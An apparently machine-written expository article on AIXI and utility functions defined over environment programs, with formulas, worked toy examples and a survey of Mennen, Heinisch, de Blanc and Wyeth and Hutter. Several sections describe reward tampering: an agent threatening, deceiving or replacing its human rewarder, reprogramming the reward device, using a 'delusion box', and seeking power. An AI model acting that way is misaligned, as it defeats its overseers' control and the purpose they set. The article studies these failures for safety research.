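# Utility functions over environment programs in AIXI-like agents

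## What does AIXI maximise, and why would a designer want to change it?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It defines, in a single formula, how a system with unlimited computing power would act in a world it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 and developed it in a 2005 book. It combines Solomonoff induction with reinforcement learning. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, makes predictions by weighing every computable hypothesis about the data. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards that follow its actions. Researchers use AIXI as a theoretical limit, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

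A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that an agent can rank outcomes and choose between gambles on them. In Hutter's AIXI, that number is total reward, which the agent receives as part of its input. The proposed change defines utility over environment programs, the agent's hypotheses about its world, so that utility depends on the events each program describes, whether or not the agent ever observes them.

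### The loop and the hypotheses

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the interaction between agent and environment in cycles numbered $k = 1, 2, \dots, m$, where $m$ is the agent's lifetime. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward $r_k$. Rewards can be scarce. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The observation and reward form the percept, and the sequence of all actions and percepts so far is the history, $h$.

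AIXI starts without knowing what produces its percepts, and its hypotheses are computer programs. An environment program $q$ takes the agent's actions and returns percepts. It runs on a universal Turing machine $U$, an abstract computer that can execute any program. The notation $U(q, a_1..a_m) = o_1r_1..o_mr_m$ means that $q$, given these actions, outputs exactly these percepts. A program reads only the actions up to the current cycle before it outputs the current percept, so the environment cannot react to the agent's future actions. To produce its output, $q$ may perform any computation, from looking up percepts in a short table to simulating a planet with people on it. Each program is deterministic, but a weighted mixture of programs can reproduce a noisy environment.

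A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a ten-bit program starts with 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program with roughly one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1 because no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one. The weighted sum over all programs is a Solomonoff-style mixture. It gives shorter programs more weight, which is a formal version of Occam's razor.

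The importance of the preference for simplicity is open to dispute. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes the mixture's reliability to the simpler fact that every hypothesis in the class has some positive weight. Suppose a predictor's penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. On a sequence of any length, the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. For a 100-bit program, the excess is at most 100 bits. Sterkenburg also points out that the weights depend on the choice of $U$. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed increase in program length, but for a given sequence, two machines can assign probabilities whose ratio is arbitrarily large. The designer's choice of machine is therefore a real assumption.

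AIXI learns by eliminating programs. Once the history contains a percept that $q$ would not have returned, AIXI permanently removes $q$ from the sum. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

### The action rule

Write $e_i$ for the percept $o_ir_i$ of cycle $i$, and $h_m$ for a complete history, which runs to the end of the agent's life. The total weight of the programs that fit such a history is

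$$W(h_m) = \sum_{q \in Q(h_m)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $Q(h_m)$ is the set of programs that return the percepts in $h_m$ when they receive its actions. In cycle $k$, AIXI then takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\, W(h_m)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The factor $W(h_m)$ is the weight of one complete history, which consists of the real history so far and one imagined continuation. The square bracket is the total reward in that continuation. Each $\sum_{e}$ runs over the percepts the environment might return in a cycle, and each $\max$ selects the best action in a later cycle. The sums and maximums alternate in order of time because the agent will already know the earlier percepts when it chooses each later action. The $\arg\max$ returns the action for the present cycle that leads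 to the highest weighted total.

A toy case with a lifetime of two cycles illustrates the rule. The agent can go left or right, its only percept is a reward of 0 or 1, and the mixture contains three programs (AIXI's actual mixture contains infinitely many).

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 4/32 | Left pays 1, right pays 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 2/32 | Right pays 1, left pays 0 |
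| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | Like A in cycle 1, like B in cycle 2 |

Suppose the agent goes left first. A reward of 1 rules out B and leaves A and C. A has four times the weight of C, so the best second move is left again. A reward of 0 rules out A and C, and the best second move is right. Under this plan A yields a total reward of 2, while B and C yield 1 each, so the weighted total is 8/32 + 2/32 + 1/32 = 11/32. The best plan that starts by going right reaches only 8/32, so AIXI goes left. The formula doesn't normalise the starting weights, which add up to 7/32 here, but doing so would divide every total by the same constant and leave the ranking unchanged.

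According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected total reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in any single environment. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI does not in general explore enough for its performance to approach the best possible over time, and that badly chosen starting weights can make it perform poorly for ever.

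AIXI is uncomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that finite computation cannot even approximate it, though it can approximate a version whose expected reward is within ε of the best. AIXI is also outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains this by comparing AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons.

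### Reward as an input

The rewards in the square bracket are symbols that $q$ outputs, and the only other property of $q$ that enters the formula is its length. Suppose a medical agent receives a reward of 1 when a monitor shows a healthy pulse. In one program the patient recovers and the monitor shows it. In another the patient dies, but a faulty monitor still shows a healthy pulse. Both programs contribute the same total reward, so the formula distinguishes them only by length. AIXI therefore values an input, and the patient's state matters to it only so far as it affects that input.

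Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, whose reward combined the condition of its battery and body with marks from a human teacher. He listed as an open question whether the robot would manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Anja Heinisch described a similar case, in which a human called Bob rewards the agent by pushing a button. A sufficiently capable AIXI could work out that threatening, deceiving or replacing Bob also gets the button pushed. If a small device computes the reward and displays it on a screen, the agent might reprogram the device.

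Bob's difficulty is that he may lose control of the reward signal once the agent is capable enough to interfere with it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis offers a case for keeping reward anyway. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal, and on that view a designer needs only to choose the signal well. But the hypothesis concerns what a signal can express, so it doesn't address the problem of control. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give this problem as a reason to generalise AIXI, citing an argument that its drive for reward would lead it to seek power to its creators' detriment, whatever rewards they chose to give.

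### Utility over the whole history

The obvious fix, which Heinisch proposed, is to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u(h)$ that scores a whole history. Reward is then the special case in which $u$ adds up the rewards in the history. She said this makes the designer's task strictly harder, because the designer must write down in advance what counts as good, and strictly safer for the same reason.

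Wyeth and Hutter have since made the idea rigorous. Their utility function covers finite as well as infinite histories, because some programs stop returning percepts, which may be interpreted as the agent's death. The percepts need not include a reward. Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change utility only slightly. Without continuity, an optimal plan may not exist. For example, if the agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle $t$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$, then waiting one more cycle is always better, but an agent that always waits gets zero utility.

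Although $u(h)$ is general, its only arguments are actions and percepts. Aslanides and colleagues observe that utility functions typically encode preferences about states of the world, which an agent in a partly observable world must infer from its percepts. A designer who writes $u(h)$ has to build that inference into the function. In the medical example, a utility function that rewards a healthy pulse in the history gives the same score to the recovered patient and the faulty monitor. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, made this objection to Heinisch's proposal. He granted that including the actions helps a little, since $u$ can then penalise actions that look like tampering with the inputs, but the penalty would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any gap.

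### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) formalised the worry about tampering. They split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which every observation passes through on its way to the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a small program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The reward also passes through the box, so the agent can program the box to report the maximum reward in every cycle.

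*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) restates the argument compactly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the agent's current estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, and $r$ is the average reward the agent expects from behaving honestly in a world with a box.

First, suppose the agent plans to use the box. If the box exists, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every cycle. Otherwise, it receives at least 0. The plan's value is therefore at least $P$.

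An honest plan earns $r$ on average if the box exists. If it does not, the plan earns at most 1, so its value is at most $rP + (1 - P)$. Using the box is certain to be better once $P > rP + (1 - P)$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

For $r = 0.6$ the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

| $P$ | Value with the box (at least) | Value without it (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
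| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The comparison favours honesty because it assumes that, in every world without a box, the honest agent gets a perfect reward and the box-user gets nothing. The agent may therefore start using the box before $P$ reaches the threshold. The threshold rises if honest behaviour earns more reward (to about 0.91 for $r = 0.9$), but it stays below 1 as long as $r$ does. Hibbard notes that the argument does not depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities, so different starting weights would not remove the problem.

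Ring and Orseau argue for this result but do not fully prove it. They present "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard notes that these are not complete proofs. The weakest step concerns $P$. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate has become as high as the argument needs. But AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from it, so it might never find the box. The designer would then be relying on the agent's ignorance for safety.

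Agents without a reward signal can have the same problem. Ring and Orseau consider a goal-seeking agent whose utility is 1 when its observations satisfy some goal, and halves with each cycle of delay. This agent can program the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal. If that sequence takes 3 cycles and reaching the goal without the box takes 10, the agent prefers the box whenever $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct forecast, would have the box display something easy to forecast. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which aims to eliminate as many hypotheses as it can, would avoid constant use of the box, because a sequence it programmed itself teaches it little about the inner environment. Hibbard regards that goal as too specialised to help a designer who wants an agent for some other purpose.

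In 1954 Olds and Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centres of their brains, the origin of the term "wireheading". Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this for agents that learn from reward. Hutter had expected AIXI to resist such temptations because an addict dies early and forgoes later reward. Ring and Orseau examined a case in which the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent has something to lose. Under simplified conditions, the best reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, so it is careful but still does not pursue the designer's purpose.

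AIXI's formula could support a different kind of goal, because each program $q$ computes a possible world, including the parts that never reach the agent's inputs. Hibbard proposes a utility function that scores the internal states of a model the agent has learned, and Mennen proposes one that depends on the program and the agent's actions.

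## How can utility be defined over environment programs?

For each complete history $h_m$, AIXI's action rule multiplies the total reward in that history by $W(h_m)$, the weight of the programs that fit it. Mennen wanted to score the program $q$ instead of the reward. He could not simply write a utility $U(q, \ldots)$ in place of the rewards, because $q$ appears only inside $W(h_m)$, as the variable of a sum, and has no meaning outside it. A little algebra removes the obstacle. (Here $U$ is the utility function and no longer the universal machine.)

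### Mennen's formula

First, write out the weight in full. The last part of AIXI's rule becomes

$$\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big] \sum_{q \in Q(h_m)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Every program in $Q(h_m)$ returns the same percepts, and therefore the same rewards. The bracket is a constant as far as the sum over programs is concerned, so it can move inside:

$$\sum_{q \in Q(h_m)} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

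The value of the expression hasn't changed, but the score now stands next to $q$. Mennen then replaced it with a utility that depends on the program and on all the agent's actions:

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \sum_{q \in Q(h_m)} U(q, a_1..a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Percepts still serve as evidence, since they determine which programs remain in $Q(h_m)$. $U$ does not need them as arguments because $q$ and the actions already determine them. If $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ is the total reward that $q$ outputs, the formula reduces to AIXI's.

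In the toy case with programs A, B and C, AIXI went left because the weighted total reward was 11/32 for left and 8/32 for right. Suppose that each program also keeps track of a patient whom the agent never observes. In A and C the patient lives only if the agent's first move is right, and in B only if it is left. Let $U$ be 1 if the patient lives and 0 otherwise. Going left now scores 2/32, the weight of B, while going right scores 4/32 + 1/32 = 5/32. An agent that maximizes $U$ therefore goes right, although the weighted total reward is higher on the left.

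### What a program fixes

A program and a sequence of actions together determine every symbol that the machine writes on its work tape, where it keeps intermediate results, and every movement of its head. If a program simulates a hospital, a patient's condition is somewhere on the tape even when the monitor is faulty. A probability distribution over percepts gives only the probability of each sequence of monitor readings, and many different computations can produce the same distribution.

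Mennen's $U$ has to run $q$ on the given actions, track everything that happens, and evaluate how desirable it is. The last step requires the designer to recognise a patient in an arbitrary pattern of symbols. In Mennen's much simpler example of a hidden event, a head prints zeros on a part of the tape the agent can't see. He noted that even this example depends on assumptions about how the universal machine works.

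A good predictive model may also not compute anything the agent doesn't perceive, as Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the 2025 papers, points out in his essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. For example, a program could leave the inhabitants of a distant village undetermined until the agent visits. This may even increase the program's weight, because it needs fewer random bits to settle their details. A utility function that searched the tape for the villagers before the visit would find none, even though the program predicts the agent's percepts well.

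The problem is worse if the real world is more complex than any program in the mixture, because then no program simulates the true state and $U$ scores only approximations. The agent gives more weight to approximations that predict its percepts well, but these need not be accurate about the features $U$ depends on.

Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) goes further and argues that even a person with full access to AIXI's environment programs could not reliably interpret them. He appeals to Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of the program's input-output behaviour. He thinks the natural things to discuss are the probabilities that the whole mixture assigns and the plans built on them. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. A designer could still recognise patients in some programs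 and assign a default utility to the rest, though the agent's behaviour would then depend heavily on the default.

### One utility function for each environment

Heinisch answered Mennen with a formulation that she called environment-specific utility. Her hypotheses are semimeasures. A semimeasure $\nu$ gives each history a number $\nu(h)$, roughly the probability that the environment returns the percepts in $h$ when the agent takes its actions. The numbers for the possible next percepts may add up to less than the number for the history so far, whereas in an ordinary probability distribution they would add up exactly. Each environment has its own utility function $u_\nu$, and the agent chooses

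$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(h_m)\, u_\nu(h_m)$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. The same history can now have a high utility in one environment and a low one in another.

Mennen had said that his agent would be in no danger of wireheading, but Heinisch replied that this is true only if the designer can specify which environments contain delusion boxes. She proved a conditional version of his statement. Suppose that one action in the last cycle builds a delusion box in some environments and does something harmless in others. If the designer has identified the environments with a box and assigned the action zero utility there, the agent takes it only when it is worth taking in the remaining environments. The proof is easy because it assumes the designer has already identified the environments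 with a box, which is the difficult part. Heinisch herself called this the same problem in different words.

Mennen thought that AIXI could handle this without much difficulty, because the agent considers both the program in which the good events happen and the program that sends the same percepts while something else happens. Both are in its mixture. This deals with uncertainty about which program is true, but it doesn't help if $U$ gives the second program the wrong score, which was Heinisch's concern.

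Mennen wanted an agent that could care about unobservable events as much as about observations, and he objected that the semimeasures in Heinisch's version may not specify any states. He saw no problem if each semimeasure comes with a deterministic program and a noisy observation channel. But if it is only a table of probabilities, there are no hidden states for $u_\nu$ to refer to. Heinisch considered the two versions more or less equivalent and asked for a counterexample. A pair of programs can serve as a counterexample if one simulates the patient and the other looks up the same readings in a table. Both compute the same $\nu$, so $u_\nu$ cannot distinguish them, while Mennen's $U$ can.

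### When expected utility exists

If $U$ lies between 0 and 100, the weighted sum is at most 100, because the weights sum to at most 1. Mennen assumed a bounded $U$ throughout.

A history-based utility function can do without this assumption if the agent has a finite lifetime. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012) notes that a finite set of percepts keeps expected utility finite. With two actions, two percepts and ten cycles, for example, there are only $4^{10}$ histories, so utility has a maximum. But there are infinitely many environment programs, however long the agent lives. A program can run for any length of time before it returns its next percept, and any number of hidden events can occur on its tape. A utility function that counted those events would be unbounded even for an agent that acted only once.

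In Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), the utility function scores an infinite sequence of percepts, and the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound. De Blanc calls a utility function computably unbounded if a program can find, for any given number, a finite sequence of percepts that guarantees a utility above it. He shows that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined, and that it is always undefined if the function is computably unbounded in both directions.

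The proof uses a function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before it halts. For each $n$, de Blanc constructs an environment that repeats the percepts seen so far and then, whatever the agent does, returns a sequence with a utility of at least $B(n)$. The environment has a short description, so its probability is at least $1/f(n)$ for some computable function $f$. When $B(n)$ exceeds $f(n)$, the product of utility and probability is at least 1. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often, so the expected utility sum has infinitely many such terms and cannot converge. More evidence doesn't help, because these environments are constructed to fit all of it.

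De Blanc thought the restriction to percepts was perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper. He compared it to assuming that a person cares about their perception of family and friends and not about the people themselves. Because of the restriction, his theorem does not apply directly to Mennen's $U$, though he suspected that the argument could extend to other kinds of utility. It does extend to the count of hidden events, because a short program can write $B(n)$ marks on its tape and then return ordinary percepts, and the penalty for its length is far too small to offset the marks.

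He noted that a designer could also admit fewer environments, or choose an uncomputable utility function, since some of these are unbounded and still have finite expectations. A bounded utility function is the simplest remedy and guarantees convergence, but if each additional life saved raises utility, the increases must eventually become negligible. Heinisch preferred to keep unbounded utilities and suggested measuring them in the Levi-Civita field, a number system with infinite and infinitesimal quantities. She did not work out whether this would make the infinite expectations comparable.

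### When a best policy exists

With a finite lifetime and finitely many actions, some action always has the highest value. Mennen also considered an agent that acts forever. Hutter's AIXI handles long lifetimes by planning only up to a cycle $m_k$ that moves forward with time, but this doesn't suit $U$, because all of the agent's actions are needed to determine what happens. Mennen therefore let the agent compare policies over an infinite future. Since there are infinitely many policies, there may be no maximum, so he used the supremum, the smallest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds.

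The difficulty is the delayed button press, which is worth $1 - 1/n$ in cycle $n$. In Mennen's equivalent 2012 example, the first $b$ stands for the press and $a$ for waiting. In cycle 10, outputting $b$ yields 0.9, while outputting $a$ leaves policies available with utilities arbitrarily close to 1. The agent compares 0.9 with 1 and waits. It waits in every later cycle for the same reason, so it never outputs $b$ and gets utility 0.

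Mennen's remedy is to require that $U$ be continuous. If a series of action sequences converges to a target sequence, meaning that each position eventually matches the target and stays matched, their utilities must converge to the target's utility. The example fails this condition because the sequences with the first $b$ in cycle 10, 100, 1,000 and so on converge to the sequence with no $b$, and their utilities approach 1, but the utility of the sequence with no $b$ is 0.

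If $U$ is bounded and continuous, the supremum is a maximum, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest supremum attains it. The proof compares the agent's policy with a sequence of policies that approach the supremum and agree with the agent's policy for more and more cycles. Almost all of the weight lies on programs for which the remaining difference in utility is tiny, and because $U$ is bounded, the other programs have too little weight to affect the total much. If $U$ isn't continuous, Mennen's fallback is for the agent to choose a policy within some small $\varepsilon$ of the supremum in the first cycle and follow it forever.

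A continuous utility function guarantees that a best policy exists, but some discontinuous functions have one too. Mennen described a variant in which outputting $a$ for ever has a utility of 1, and a third action, $c$, reduces utility by 1,000 if it comes before any $b$. The agent should output $a$ for ever if it trusts itself to keep doing so. But suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of outputting $c$ by accident in every future cycle. Delaying $b$ from cycle $n$ to cycle $n+1$ then gains $1/(n(n+1))$ and loses about 0.001 on average, so the agent should output $b$ in cycle 32.

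Continuity has an effect similar to discounting, which multiplies later rewards by ever smaller factors. Heinisch disliked discounting because it distorts the designer's utility function. Mennen agreed that it is inelegant but thought some unequal treatment of time was unavoidable. He said that a reward in every second cycle should be better than a reward in every third, but the rewards in the two sequences can be paired one to one, so a rule that ignores their timing cannot rank one sequence above the other.

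### Hypotheses that stop predicting

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter define a non-negative utility function $u(h)$ over histories rather than programs. The agent's beliefs are a mixture of semimeasures with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, as in Heinisch's version, and its policy maximises the expected value of $u$. Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework covers Mennen's proposal, but it does so only indirectly, through Heinisch's proof that for every environment-specific utility, some history-based utility leads to the same actions.

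Their main problem arises from hypotheses that predict a finite stretch of history and then nothing more. AIXI cannot leave these out, because no algorithm can identify all the programs that will eventually stop returning percepts. Suppose that after some history a hypothesis gives a probability of 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to the other. The missing 0.2 is the semimeasure loss, defined as

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

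where $x$ is the sequence so far and $xa$ is the same sequence with one more symbol.

One reading treats the loss as the agent's chance of death, so the history ends here with a probability of 0.2. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure with a total of 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the probability of ending at $x$ is $L_\nu(x)$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses an equivalent device, a symbol outside the alphabet that receives the missing probability. Under this reading, a designer has to assign utilities to histories that end.

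The other reading treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, so the 0.2 could belong to any continuation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the 0.2 among the continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case expected utility.

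Suppose the first percept leads to a utility of 10 and the second to 4, and these are the best and worst continuations. The result then depends on how the missing 0.2 is treated.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Death, with a utility of 0 for a history that ends here | 6.2 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 7.0 |
| Solomonoff's normalisation, which scales 0.5 and 0.3 up until they add up to 1 | 7.75 |

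If utility is total discounted reward, and rewards are never negative and can be 0, the death and ignorance readings give the same value, because death and the worst continuation both yield zero reward from then on. AIXI researchers already use this value.

A case without a zero reward separates them. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 pays 1 in every cycle, and action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward in cycle $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. An agent that always chooses action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a chance of $2^{-t}$ of still being paid in cycle $t$, so it gets

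$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Under the death reading, the safe action is better. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives action 2 a higher value than 2/3, because 0 is not a possible reward. The worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, which adds up to 1, and the chance of receiving 2 adds 1/3. The total is 4/3, so under the ignorance reading the agent prefers the action that may end the interaction.

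Mennen's formula has a version of this problem too. A program that stops before cycle $m$ fits no complete history, so it contributes zero whatever value $U$ assigns it. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid such programs if all utilities are positive, and to steer towards them if all are negative. Adding a constant to a utility function normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can reverse them. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had earlier found the corresponding effect in AIXI, which behaves suicidally when all rewards are negative.

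In his essay, Wyeth argues against interpreting the end of the percept stream as the agent's death. AIXI's hypotheses describe a stream of percepts, not the machine that runs the agent. Simple histories are likely stopping points for a program, and most of them have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also expect its body to be destroyed without expecting the stream to end, since it might predict that its percepts will be blank and its actions will have no effect.

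Wyeth is less sure about pessimism, and sees no philosophical reason why an ignorant agent should assume the worst. One commenter replied that an agent can't optimise what it knows nothing about, so those outcomes will tend to be worse than the ones it has arranged, which justifies some pessimism. Wyeth also mentions a technical argument for pessimism. If a program can calculate the worst continuation of a history, the mixture contains a short program that behaves normally to the end of the history and then produces that continuation. But the same construction works for the best continuation.

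### Computability and later work

The choice of reading also affects how well a program could approximate the agent's values. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it and never fall. It is limit-computable if the estimates converge but may go up and down. An ordinary Turing machine can't approximate anything beyond this level, as Leike and Hutter explain. Wyeth and Hutter show that if $u$ is continuous and lower semicomputable, then under the ignorance reading both the value of a policy and the value of the best policy are lower semicomputable.

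The death reading can lose this property, for example when rewards are negative. The probability that a history ends at $x$ is $\nu(x)$ minus the sum of $\nu$ over the continuations of $x$. Better estimates raise both terms, so the estimated difference can rise or fall. The practical gain from the ignorance reading is small, because existing results on approximating AIXI to within $\varepsilon$ need only limit computability. Wyeth and Hutter's conference paper gives only proof ideas and leaves the full proofs to a journal article. In *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), Wyeth writes that he doesn't expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write down, and that the paper doesn't attempt it.

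Work in 2026 has concentrated on agents' beliefs and on computability. *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2026) classifies functions of real numbers by their degree of uncomputability, which is useful because a value function adds and multiplies uncomputable probabilities. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth and colleagues announced in July, lists as an open question how an ideal predictor should turn the mixture into a proper probability distribution.

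One option is to mix only hypotheses that never stop. Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026) proves that a limit-computable mixture of all computable probability measures exists, contrary to a conjecture by Hutter and Muchnik. Such a mixture has no missing probability, so a designer would not have to decide whether to interpret it as death or ignorance. The result applies to sequence prediction, so an agent would need a version for environments that respond to its actions. The hypotheses in the mixture are also distributions over symbols, so a utility function that scores hidden events would still need programs or some other description of states.

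## Can program-based utility produce behaviour that history-based utility cannot?

For every program-based utility function, there is a history-based one that leads to the same actions. Heinisch proved this in a few lines, in reply to Mennen. Even an agent that cares whether a patient is alive regardless of what the monitor shows will act the same as some agent whose utility function scores only actions and percepts.

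### The equivalence lemma

For each complete history $h$, Heinisch's environment-specific action rule computes the following sum, where $w_\nu$ is short for the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$:

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h)\, u_\nu(h)$$

Let $\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h)$ be the probability that the whole mixture gives to $h$, and define a single utility function over histories:

$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h)\, u_\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

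The fraction $w_\nu\, \nu(h)/\xi(h)$ is the posterior weight of $\nu$, the probability that the agent would give to $\nu$ after seeing $h$. So $u(h)$ is the average utility of $h$ across environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

An agent that maximises the expected value of $u$ computes $\xi(h)\,u(h)$ for each complete history $h$. The factor $\xi(h)$ cancels the denominator of $u(h)$ and leaves the sum in Heinisch's rule. The rest of the rule takes only these numbers as input and alternates sums over percepts with maxima over actions. Both agents therefore give every plan the same value and choose the same action, provided they break ties the same way. If $\xi(h)$ is zero, the history contributes nothing, so $u(h)$ can take any value. Conversely, a designer who starts with a history-based $u$ can use it as the utility function of every environment.

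The lemma also covers *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, where $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ scores a program and the agent's actions. Each program either fits a history $h$ or does not, so the average runs over $Q(h)$, the programs that fit, with weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Mennen's $U$ can give different scores to two programs with identical percepts, but the agent can never find out which of the two it is in, so only the weighted average of the scores affects its actions.

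### A diamond and a picture of one

Suppose an agent acts once and two programs remain consistent with its history. In program D, which is 3 bits long, a diamond lies in the ground. In program P, which is 4 bits long, the ground holds only a picture of a diamond. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so the agent gives D a probability of 2/3 and P a probability of 1/3. It can dig or cover its camera with a photograph of a diamond. Both actions produce the same image in both programs. $U$ is 1 if the agent digs up a real diamond and 0 otherwise.

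| Action | $U$ in D | $U$ in P | Averaged utility $u(h)$ | $u(h)$ times the history's weight of 6/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/32 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program-based rule gives 4/32 × 1 + 2/32 × 0 = 4/32 for digging and 0 for covering the camera, as in the last column. The history-based agent also digs, and it can tell the two cases apart because the history records its action as well as the image. A utility function of percepts alone would score both actions equally, so the lemma fails for such functions. The delusion box therefore defeats any agent that values only what it perceives, and any history-based agent whose designer chose $u$ badly, but it doesn't defeat history-based utility as such.

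The averaged utility also gives the agent a reason to investigate. Suppose the agent must choose between digging and taking a piece of quartz worth 0.5 in both programs. Without further evidence it digs, for an expected utility of 2/3. If it can first probe the ground and learn which program it is in, it digs in D and takes the quartz in P, for an expected utility of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 5/6. The averaged function gives the same 5/6, because only one program fits the history after the probe, so the average equals that program's score.

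History-based utility can match many other behaviours too, so its ability to match this one is less surprising. Vanessa Kosoy (2019) points out in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* that when rewards may depend on the history, it is easy to construct one that makes any given policy optimal. For example, if a designer assigns 1 to every history in which the agent has walked in circles and 0 to all others, an agent that walks in circles maximises its utility. Heinisch's lemma is stronger, since the averaged function preserves the value of every plan, not just the choice of the best one. Still, a designer comparing the two kinds of utility has to look at what each one requires them to write down.

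### The cost of the averaged function

The first drawback is that $u$ depends on the agent's prior. Suppose a different universal machine makes P 3 bits long and D 4 bits long. The posterior weights then swap, and digging is worth 1/3. An agent with the same $U$ takes the quartz, but an agent that kept the old history-based function would still score the dug-up image at 2/3 and dig. Because $u$ has the prior built into it, a designer who improves the prior has to recompute the utility of every history.

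Nobody could average $U$ by hand, because each history requires its own sum over infinitely many programs. A machine could do the averaging, but it would need $U$ as an input, so the designer would still have to write the program-based function.

The averaged function is also harder to compute. Suppose that every $u_\nu$ is non-negative and lower semicomputable, so that a machine can approximate it from below. Then $\xi(h)$ and the numerator of $u(h)$ are also lower semicomputable, because a machine that runs all programs in parallel finds more and more that fit $h$. Their ratio does not inherit this property. In the diamond example, a machine that has found only D estimates the utility of digging as (4/32)/(4/32) = 1. The estimate falls to 2/3 when the machine finds P, and rises to 5/7 if it then finds a 5-bit program with a real diamond.

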